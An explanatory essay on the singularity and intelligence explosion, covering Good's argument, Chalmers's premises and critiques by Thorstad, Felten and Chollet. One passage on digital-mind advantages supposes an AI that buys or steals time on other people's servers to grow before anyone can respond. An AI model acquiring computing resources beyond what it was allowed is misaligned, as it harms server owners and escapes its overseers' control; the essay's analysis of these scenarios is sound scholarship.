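# The Singularity as an Intelligence Explosion: Causes, Effects and Criticisms

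## Three meanings of the singularity and what the third one claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology, and AI above all, changes the world so fast or so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and from physics, where the best-known singularity lies at the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history dates from the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological change and the "essential singularity" it seemed to be approaching. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularised the word. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied it to the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, which von Neumann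 probably did not have in mind.

People have since used the word for quite different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he founded. He called the schools accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For each, he separated a core claim from a strong claim that goes much further.

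The confusion Yudkowsky complained of persists. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way, and also that it was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Under Yudkowsky's classification, Altman was describing accelerating change, which leaves open whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

### The three schools

The core claim of accelerating change is that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce later ones, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that this progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. The best-known advocate of accelerating change is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

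A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over every equal period, and the time it takes to double is called its doubling time. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) illustrates this with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about four billion grains, the harvest of one large field. By the end he has 18 million trillion, which would take fields covering twice the area of the Earth to grow. The growth rate is the same throughout, but each square holds more grains than all the earlier squares combined.

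Kurzweil thinks technology grows faster than this. By his count, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Such growth, whose percentage rate keeps rising, is called super-exponential. He extends the pattern to technology as a whole and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Others can check his computing figures, but his figure for overall progress is much harder to check because progress has no agreed unit.

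The event horizon is Vinge's thesis. He describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The core claim is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for about a hundred thousand years, and a technology that surpasses them would make the future different in kind from everything before it. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind could know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, since anyone who could predict its moves could play chess as well as it did.

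This claim looks too strong. A club player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict who will win the game. Kurzweil similarly objects that humans can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, even if they miss most of the detail.

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than either of these. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lists a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long, and a 1959 text in which I. J. Good described the mechanism that he would later name. Good was a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. The classic statement is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In the passage that Vinge and many others have quoted from it, Good defines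 an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Once such a machine exists, he writes, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. In steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
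2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than humans can, and humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same again, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Philosophers have argued over whether the last step follows. None of the steps specifies how quickly machines would improve. They allow for a decade between one machine and the next, or for improvements that get smaller each time. They don't include a date either. Good wrote elsewhere in the paper that somebody would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on that prediction.

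Yudkowsky's strong version adds a claim about speed. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and machines reach superintelligence, meaning minds vastly more powerful than human ones, before they run into physical limits. The comparison shows how much the outcome depends on the average number of further improvements each one sets off. If a hundred improvements lead to ninety more, and those to eighty-one, the chain dies out after about a thousand in all, but if a hundred lead to a hundred and ten, it keeps growing.

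Good was thinking of machines, but the loop does not strictly need them. According to LessWrong, a discussion site much influenced by Yudkowsky's ideas, people with genetically altered or computer-augmented brains could also use their improved intelligence to improve intelligence further. Most recent work, however, is about AI.

Yudkowsky holds that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose somebody extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099, and expects smarter-than-human AI well before then. If Vinge's strong claim is right, the forecast is worthless, because by 2099 superhuman minds will be deciding what happens to computers. If the strong version of the intelligence explosion is right, the forecast is far too low, because those minds will work much faster than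 the engineers whose record produced the curve. These last two claims also conflict with each other, because predicting that AI will surge to superintelligence is a prediction about the world after smarter-than-human minds, which nobody can make if Vinge's strong claim is right.

Vinge, Kurzweil and Good each draw on more than one school, so criticism is better aimed at a particular claim than at a person. Vinge quotes Good's argument with approval and calls the intellectual runaway "the essence of the Singularity". Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, who make themselves more intelligent still, which is Good's loop with enhanced humans in place of machines. Good says that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, then asks "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", which is close to the event horizon view.

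### What is supposed to be new about this loop

Feedback is common in technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. One could say the same of machine tools or printing. So why should AI be different from these earlier technologies?

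The usual answer is that in every earlier loop, the human brain hardly changed. People gained better tools, more colleagues, more books and faster calculators, but a human brain always had to think of the next improvement. In Good's loop, the inventor is itself the product that gets better. Kurzweil writes that intelligence would then be "no longer of fixed capacity".

Chan and colleagues, whose many co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, give a more careful version. They treat the difference as one of degree, based on how much the present generation contributes to making the next. A chip-design program speeds up only some of an engineer's tasks, and the remaining tasks soon limit overall progress. An AI system that takes over more and more research tasks speeds up a growing share of the work. In support, they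 argue that if AI systems matched expert researchers at running costs like those of today's systems, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

That comparison shows why the loop could be strong, but it is far from showing that it will be. A million researchers do not make discoveries a thousand times as fast as a thousand do, because they duplicate one another's work, wait for the same equipment and use up the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but their converse example, that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of its present researchers, is harder to dismiss.

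### Computing power, software and hardware

The recent debate relies on a few concepts that Good did not have. The most important is compute, the field's word for computing power, which an AI company uses in three ways. Training compute goes into making a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers until the model does its task well. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, mostly on smaller models, to see which to use in the next large one. Inference compute goes into running finished models, whether they answer customers or do research for the company itself.

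Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of about 700, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. This is a narrow measure, because it covers only matching a seven-year-old model at a single task. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also cover what models can do with their training and how the gains depend on model size.

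Efficiency matters to an intelligence explosion because it increases the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If a company's chips can run a thousand copies of an AI researcher, halving the compute each copy needs would let them run two thousand. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much.

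This is an improvement in software, which Chan and colleagues define broadly to include the data, algorithms, code and working methods of AI research. An improvement in hardware means better chips or more of them. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips typically take years because factories and data centres must be built first. Much of the recent literature therefore concentrates on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from software alone while the stock of hardware stayed roughly the same.

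Software gains also come in two kinds. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes capability improvements, which let AI systems do research tasks they couldn't do before, from efficiency improvements, which let them do more research with the same compute on tasks they already do. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough, and faster progress in one can't compensate for too little in the other.

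A good objection to one meaning of the singularity can be a poor objection to another. The end of Moore's law, for example, would deprive accelerating change of its most famous trend and undermine the dates based on it. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, but he argued that integrated circuits were only the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and that a sixth would take over. He was extrapolating from four transitions, and if the sixth technology is late, everything he predicts will be late too. A software-driven intelligence explosion does not need better chips, because its feedback loop runs through algorithms, though without them it would have fewer machines for experiments, which is a real disadvantage.

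Vinge is somewhere in between. He forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he based this largely on the trend in hardware. He also wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would level off early in the 21st century, because engineers could not automate the complex design work needed to continue the trend.

Diminishing returns challenge the central claim of the intelligence explosion but barely affect the event horizon. Chan and colleagues note that in computer chips, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour, because researchers pick the easy discoveries first. If AI research is like that, and strongly enough, each generation of AI systems will find less to improve than the one before, and the loop will run down. Yet a mind smarter than any human would be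 no easier to predict if it took eighty years of ever harder work to build. In that case, Vinge would have to give up his view that change speeds up sharply afterwards, but not his claim about the limits of foresight.

### What authors now mean by "intelligence explosion"

Even writers within the third school use their terms differently. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the far more extreme case of AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and focus mostly on a weaker condition they call self-sustaining acceleration. A few weeks later, Tadepalli called that weaker condition a "software-driven intelligence explosion".

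| Source | Term | What has to happen | Do outside inputs stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less | Not required |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Not specified |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities | Yes: no growth in human labour, training compute and so on |
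| Tadepalli | Software-driven intelligence explosion | AI progress accelerates and sustains its own acceleration | Yes: fixed compute and human labour |

Infinity is the easiest meaning to set aside, because no physical quantity reaches it. Even Kurzweil, a bold forecaster, insists that growth rates will stay finite. In some simple equations for the feedback loop, AI progress does reach infinity at a definite date, and "singular growth" is a clearer name for that behaviour. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Chan et al., 2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of an intelligence explosion, treats the infinity as the point at which its model breaks down, not as a prediction.

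Compressed years and self-sustaining acceleration are harder to tell apart, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the pace of AI progress rises by five per cent a year with no extra people or chips. That is self-sustaining acceleration, but it would take about fifty years before a month brought as much progress as a year does now. Or suppose automation makes research twelve times as fast for two years, after which the good ideas run out. Two decades of progress would have arrived in two years, and Chan and colleagues could fairly call it an intelligence explosion, although the acceleration did not sustain itself for long. The compressed years matter most for an explosion's effects on the world. Self-sustaining acceleration matters because it is the most likely way for the compression to continue.

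None of these definitions requires the change to be sudden. AISafety.info, a website that explains the field's vocabulary, uses "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" only for a quick and abrupt passage to superintelligence. It cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a "slow takeoff", a continuous process that eventually becomes very fast.

Full automation of AI research is a separate claim. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, without help and at equal cost. This definition doesn't specify the pace of progress. At a company where AI systems do all the research, the workforce might grow tenfold while the remaining problems become so much harder that efficiency still doubles every nine months, as it did under human researchers. Research there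 would be fully automated, but progress would be no faster. Good inferred an explosion directly from machines that design machines, and Cunningham and colleagues cite his sentence as an example of the mistake of treating automation as sufficient for an explosion. If ideas get harder to find, or some other input limits the loop, the explosion may never come.

Progress could also speed up sharply while humans still do part of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research sets off an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. And even if research can be automated, regulation or slow adoption could keep people doing it.

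## The argument in words, from Good to Chalmers, and its critics

Good made his argument in a few sentences, and academics paid it little attention for decades. The philosopher David Chalmers thought this was a shame. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is false. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) answers 26 published commentaries on the paper. Chalmers counted seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators, only three of whom had engaged with the premises in detail.

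### Chalmers's premises

The argument uses three levels of machine. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Then:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
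3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", explained below. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. Someone could therefore accept all four lines and still deny that years' worth of AI progress will ever happen in months.

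The main support for the first line, the equivalence premise, comes from the brain. The brain is a machine in the sense that its parts obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life.

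Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers later gave this argument a secondary role. Intelligence may evolve on very few planets, but only those planets have anyone to notice it. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weak evidence that it is easy to produce.

The second line, the extension premise, depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation may not be either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm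 or train the system for longer. The premise requires only a small step beyond the best human, so it fails only if humans are at or very near a ceiling, or if no easy path leads from human intelligence to anything higher, either of which would be a strange coincidence.

The third line, the amplification premise, has to cover a much larger increase in intelligence. Suppose the first machine to surpass its creators does so by a margin δ. If it can design another machine that is ahead of it by at least δ, and each later machine can do the same, the series will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. To explain why each machine could do this, Chalmers uses the proportionality thesis, which holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. For example, a designer who is 10% more intelligent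 can build a machine that is 10% more intelligent.

The thesis has to hold only until superintelligence is reached. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in ability, 49 generations of 10% improvement are enough, but the thesis must hold for all of them, and the first two premises give no support for that. The argument therefore depends mostly on the amplification premise. Chalmers agrees that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

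A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban on research, and a machine that does not want a successor. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are a lack of motivation and active prevention. He keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost empty if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence. But he concedes in a footnote that the line is blurry for shortages of resources. If AI systems run short of chips, one can say either that they had the capacity to build better successors and were thwarted, or that they never had it. The first description preserves the argument but makes it less informative about what will happen.

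Many critics complain that intelligence is not a single quantity. Chalmers has a good answer, because his argument can be made without the word "intelligence". It requires a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at building systems with still more of it. Programming skill is a candidate. The argument also requires that, as this capacity increases, so do others that people care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons. Whether they do is a separate question, and the answer may vary by capacity, since machines could become vastly better programmers but only slightly wiser.

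### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

Suppose the first superhuman machine is 10% more capable than its makers. It designs a machine that is 5% better than itself, which designs one that is 2.5% better again, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good said it would. Yet the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ... approaches only about 1.21, so no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the people who started the series.

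The table compares this with two other patterns. Ability is shown as a multiple of the starting level.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit, but the first doubling takes about 620 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never reaches 1.22 |

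All three series begin with the same 10%, so nobody could tell them apart from the first superhuman machine alone. The middle row also shows that gains can shrink without growth ever reaching a ceiling. "Diminishing returns" can mean either slow, endless growth or growth that stops, and it takes some care to find out which a critic means.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott similarly objected in his commentary that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument defines each machine as at least δ better than the last, which rules such a series out. He is right that the conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise would be false if the increases shrank as McDermott described.

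A schoolteacher in one of Chalmers's audiences made the point another way, by defining a superteacher as somebody whom we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone will believe its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that it fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and because the pupils' brains have limits. Designing AI may be different, but that would depend on facts about AI design rather than on the form of the argument.

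As evidence that AI design is different, Chalmers points out that fairly small differences in people's capacity for design seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

The philosopher David Thorstad, the most thorough recent critic, points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example samples a single moment near the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made. Rapid gains at that moment are weak evidence of what would happen in the fortieth round of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers, so the example seems to be about a talent for design. It is also not obvious that Turing's talent for design was only slightly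 above average, or that his machines could design anything at all. These objections succeed, and they leave the proportionality thesis as a reasonable conjecture with very little support.

### Yudkowsky's question about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much each improvement contributes to the next, and treats this as a question about returns on investment. An AI system can use its thinking to get faster chips, more chips or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. The open problem is how large the return on this reinvested thinking is, and whether it holds up over many rounds.

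He makes his earlier comparison with a chain reaction more exact by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Fermi raised k by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons, until k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A doubling at that value takes roughly 1,150 rounds, which lasted two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting these late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

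The uranium example separates two questions that Good did not distinguish, which are how much each round of improvement returns and how long a round takes. Even with the same return, the length of a round can determine whether anybody has time to react. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing that AI must behave like uranium.

He then describes three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below one. Each equal step in performance takes a multiple of the previous effort, so an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*. With logarithms to base ten, for example, an AI that puts in a million units of work gains 6 units. If it reinvests them, it has 1,000,006 units to work with, and its return rises only to about 6.000003. In this world, a million copies of a brilliant scientist achieve little more than one copy would, and life continues much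 as before for centuries.

In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy. People have long reinvested the proceeds of their discoveries, and growth has been roughly exponential. As AI systems gradually take over more of the work, growth speeds up gradually too. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson. It is hardly conservative, since Hanson forecasts that the world economy will double every month to every year.

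Yudkowsky speaks of an intelligence explosion only in the third of these worlds, where k is well above one and each round is short. He bases his case for it partly on human evolution and partly on the claim that people could never use their inventions to improve their own brains, whereas an AI system could improve itself this way.

### What a digital mind could do at once

This is the main reason to expect AI to differ from the teachers. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, lists advantages that a digital mind would have from the start.

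An AI can run in many places at once, because copying it means copying a file. Each human researcher needs about twenty-five years of upbringing and education, while a copy of an AI researcher starts with everything the original has learned. An AI can also run faster on a faster chip, with no change to its design. Engineers, or the system itself, can edit its code, test the change on a copy and go back to the old version if the new one is worse, which can't be done with a brain. An AI can also spread onto more hardware, while the skull limits the size of a brain. Yudkowsky imagines a system that buys or steals time on other people's servers, and so grows by orders of magnitude before anyone has built a new chip factory.

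These advantages are real, and they would probably bring a quick burst of progress after human-level AI arrives. But the burst alone would not create a feedback loop, because a company can fill its chips with copies only once. After that, it must buy more chips or do research to make each copy use less computing power, which again raises the question of how much progress each round of research yields. Copies of one mind are also likely to share its blind spots, which makes a thousand of them less useful than a thousand different people.

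Thorstad makes the same complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes several ways in which a new AI might improve quickly. Programmers might simplify a simulated brain so that it runs faster, let an AI read the whole Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds all of these plausible, but he objects that they are the kind of easy gain that comes early with any new technology, and that Bostrom gives no reason to expect such gains to continue until superintelligence. Humanity as a whole already has the Library of Congress, and that knowledge has improved its abilities only to a limited extent.

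### Does more speed mean more intelligence?

The most dramatic version of the argument is about speed. Suppose that human-level AI systems design computer chips, and that doubling a chip's speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. Even an infinite series of doublings would take only four years in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Physical limits would stop it at some point, but probably not until the machines were far faster than brains.

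If each new generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence both grow beyond any finite level within four years, at least on paper. If the gains in intelligence shrink as in the earlier example, there are still infinitely many generations in four years, but intelligence rises by only about 21%. Chalmers accepts that neither kind of explosion requires the other.

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who contributed one of the commentaries, questioned whether a speed explosion would be an intelligence explosion. If minds in a simulated world and everything around them sped up by the same factor, nobody inside would notice, because each thought would still take the same number of ticks of every clock there. It would be odd to say that the minds had become more intelligent. Chalmers still lists Hutter among the four commentators who wholeheartedly think a singularity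 likely.

Chalmers admits that the boundary is hard to draw. He replies that the speed-up is unlikely to be uniform, since parts of the world would keep their old pace and give the fast minds something to compare themselves with. He also imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even with algorithms no better than theirs, it would be far beyond us, perhaps as far as we are beyond a dog.

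This is a good reply about the effects on the world, since nobody facing such a being would be reassured to hear that it was merely fast. But a fast mind gets its full advantage only on tasks where thinking is what takes the time. The Manhattan Project also had to build factories and test a bomb, and faster thinking does not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

### Does intelligence depend on its setting?

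The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a widely read 2017 essay, arguing that intelligence depends on its setting. A human brain does impressive things because it has a human body, a language, a school system and the accumulated tools of a civilisation. The same brain, left on a desert island from birth, would not discover calculus. If most of a person's ability comes from outside the brain, improving the brain itself may achieve little, and a machine that rewrites its own code in isolation would face the same limit. Chollet added that the world already contains self-improving systems. Science is one, since it produces the instruments and methods that scientists use to do more science, yet it advances steadily rather than explosively.

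Chalmers had faced an early form of the first objection from commentators who stressed embodiment and culture. He answered that AI developers can build these in by giving an AI system a body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. This is a good reply to the claim that machines can't have what humans have, but it is a weaker defense of the scenario in which a lone program becomes a superintelligence by itself, because a whole society of machines, with instruments and laboratories, takes longer to improve than a piece of code. Chollet's point is therefore a stronger argument about how fast an intelligence explosion would be than about whether one is possible. It is also weaker when the AI systems work inside a large company that already has the setting they need.

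Yudkowsky replied at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He said he was assessing only whether Chollet's arguments were valid, because even someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible should not accept bad arguments for that conclusion. His best argument against the example of science is one he had already given in 2013, that science has always relied on brains it could not improve. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will progress at the same steady rate. It is not evidence that AI will progress faster, because we can infer little from the history of science about how fast progress would be if the intelligence doing the research could also be improved.

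### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad grants more than most sceptics do, accepting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He attacks only the claim about growth, beginning with how much growth the hypothesis needs. If intelligence grew exponentially at 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that increase would take twenty years. Most advocates therefore assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

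Bostrom gets this result by dividing the design effort that goes into a system by what he calls recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. In the explosive version, recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent. He supports this with Moore's law, assuming that computers kept doubling in capacity while the effort behind them stayed about the same. Thorstad replies that the effort rose many times over, so improvement was getting harder, and the history supports him on this point.

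Thorstad then lists reasons why growth should slow down. The first, a familiar one, is that ideas get harder to find. He compares this to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are deeper and warier. Replacing the human angler with an AI does not help, because the remaining fish are still harder to catch. A small decline in each round also adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

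The best reply to the pond analogy is that in an intelligence explosion, each catch brings more and better anglers, so the total catch can keep rising even as each fish gets harder to land. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad himself notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, for example, find that growth can explode even when adding more machines and workers brings diminishing returns, provided that the returns to producing ideas fall slowly enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that they reach this result only with some very large assumptions, among them that new knowledge fully makes up for the diminishing returns to everything else. Diminishing returns therefore need not prevent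 an explosion, but much depends on numbers that people have to assume.

Bottlenecks are the next reason. Suppose a process has ten equal parts and AI speeds up nine of them. The whole process runs about 5.3 times as fast if those nine run ten times as fast, and about 9.9 times as fast if they run a thousand times as fast. It can never run more than ten times as fast, because the last part takes as long as before. Thorstad expects some such part to remain, whether in the algorithms themselves or in mining, energy supply and factory construction.

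This is a serious objection, but a tenfold speed-up would still bring ten years of AI progress in one year. That counts as an intelligence explosion if the term means compressing years of progress into months. It doesn't meet Thorstad's definition, which requires machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Part of his disagreement with current writers is therefore about the size of the event they have in mind.

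The slow part may also speed up. The most obvious bottlenecks in AI research are experiments and training runs, which take computing time however clever the researcher is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If that continues, software progress would ease its own bottleneck even if the hardware stayed the same. This reply is plausible for software, but it doesn't apply to chip factories, and it assumes that researchers will not need larger experiments as the problems get harder.

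Thorstad also cites physical constraints. Transistors are now not far from the size of atoms, and chips that use more energy overheat. Chalmers would agree that physics sets a limit somewhere, but he writes that human thought is unlikely to be close to it. Both can be right, because a limit far above human intelligence leaves room for an explosion even if progress toward that limit is hard.

### Felten and the chess computers

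Ed Felten, a computer scientist, arrived at a similar scepticism from the theory of computation. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he argues that machine intelligence will not literally become infinite, because virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Christiano disputed this in a comment below the post, pointing out that the growth rate of the human population had itself risen from 0.001% to 1% a year over the long run. He agreed that no such rise can last for ever, but thought the useful question was whether there is room for growth rates of 10% or 100% a year, which most people would be happy to call a singularity. Felten's objection works against the idea that growth will become infinite, but few of the people he disagrees with rely on that idea.

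Felten's stronger argument is about chess. His chart, quoted in Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018), shows the strength of chess computers since the 1980s in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. Computing power grew exponentially over those three decades, and the algorithms improved at a similar pace, yet the ratings rose in a nearly straight line. In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten says he finds it very plausible that designing machines follows the same pattern. If a machine's rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Going from 100 units of time to 200 would multiply its intelligence by only about 2.3.

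Thorstad extends the argument beyond chess, citing Thompson and colleagues, who found that computing power grew exponentially while performance in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly. He adds that the best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

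However, the Elo scale creates a problem for the chess example. A player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a 1,000-point lead makes them more than 300 to 1. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of skill at chess, but the odds might be more useful for some purposes, such as betting.

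Chalmers recognized that this difficulty is general. If his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Changing the scale can also undermine Felten's and Thorstad's arguments against an explosion. This objection is weaker for weather forecasts, where accuracy is closer to what people actually want. But none of these tasks is making better AI, which is the task that matters for an intelligence explosion. Whether an explosion occurs depends on how much further improvement a given improvement makes possible, and neither an Elo chart nor a transistor count measures that.

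### Who has to prove what

Felten puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and Thorstad does so even more firmly. Thorstad writes that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that people should give the hypothesis a low probability until somebody provides it. He does not present any one of his obstacles as decisive, so answering one leaves the others in place. His general warning about extrapolation is also sound. The world's population grew so fast for part of the twentieth century that one well-known model had it reaching infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

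This burden is fair for the strongest versions, in which machines race to a thousand times human intelligence, but harder to justify for a temporary tenfold acceleration or for the bare claim that returns might be high enough. A low starting probability also needs support. If nobody has measured the returns, saying they are surely too low is as much a guess as saying they are surely high enough. Chalmers divides the burden more evenly, asking opponents to say where the argument fails and proponents to show that the obstacles are absent.

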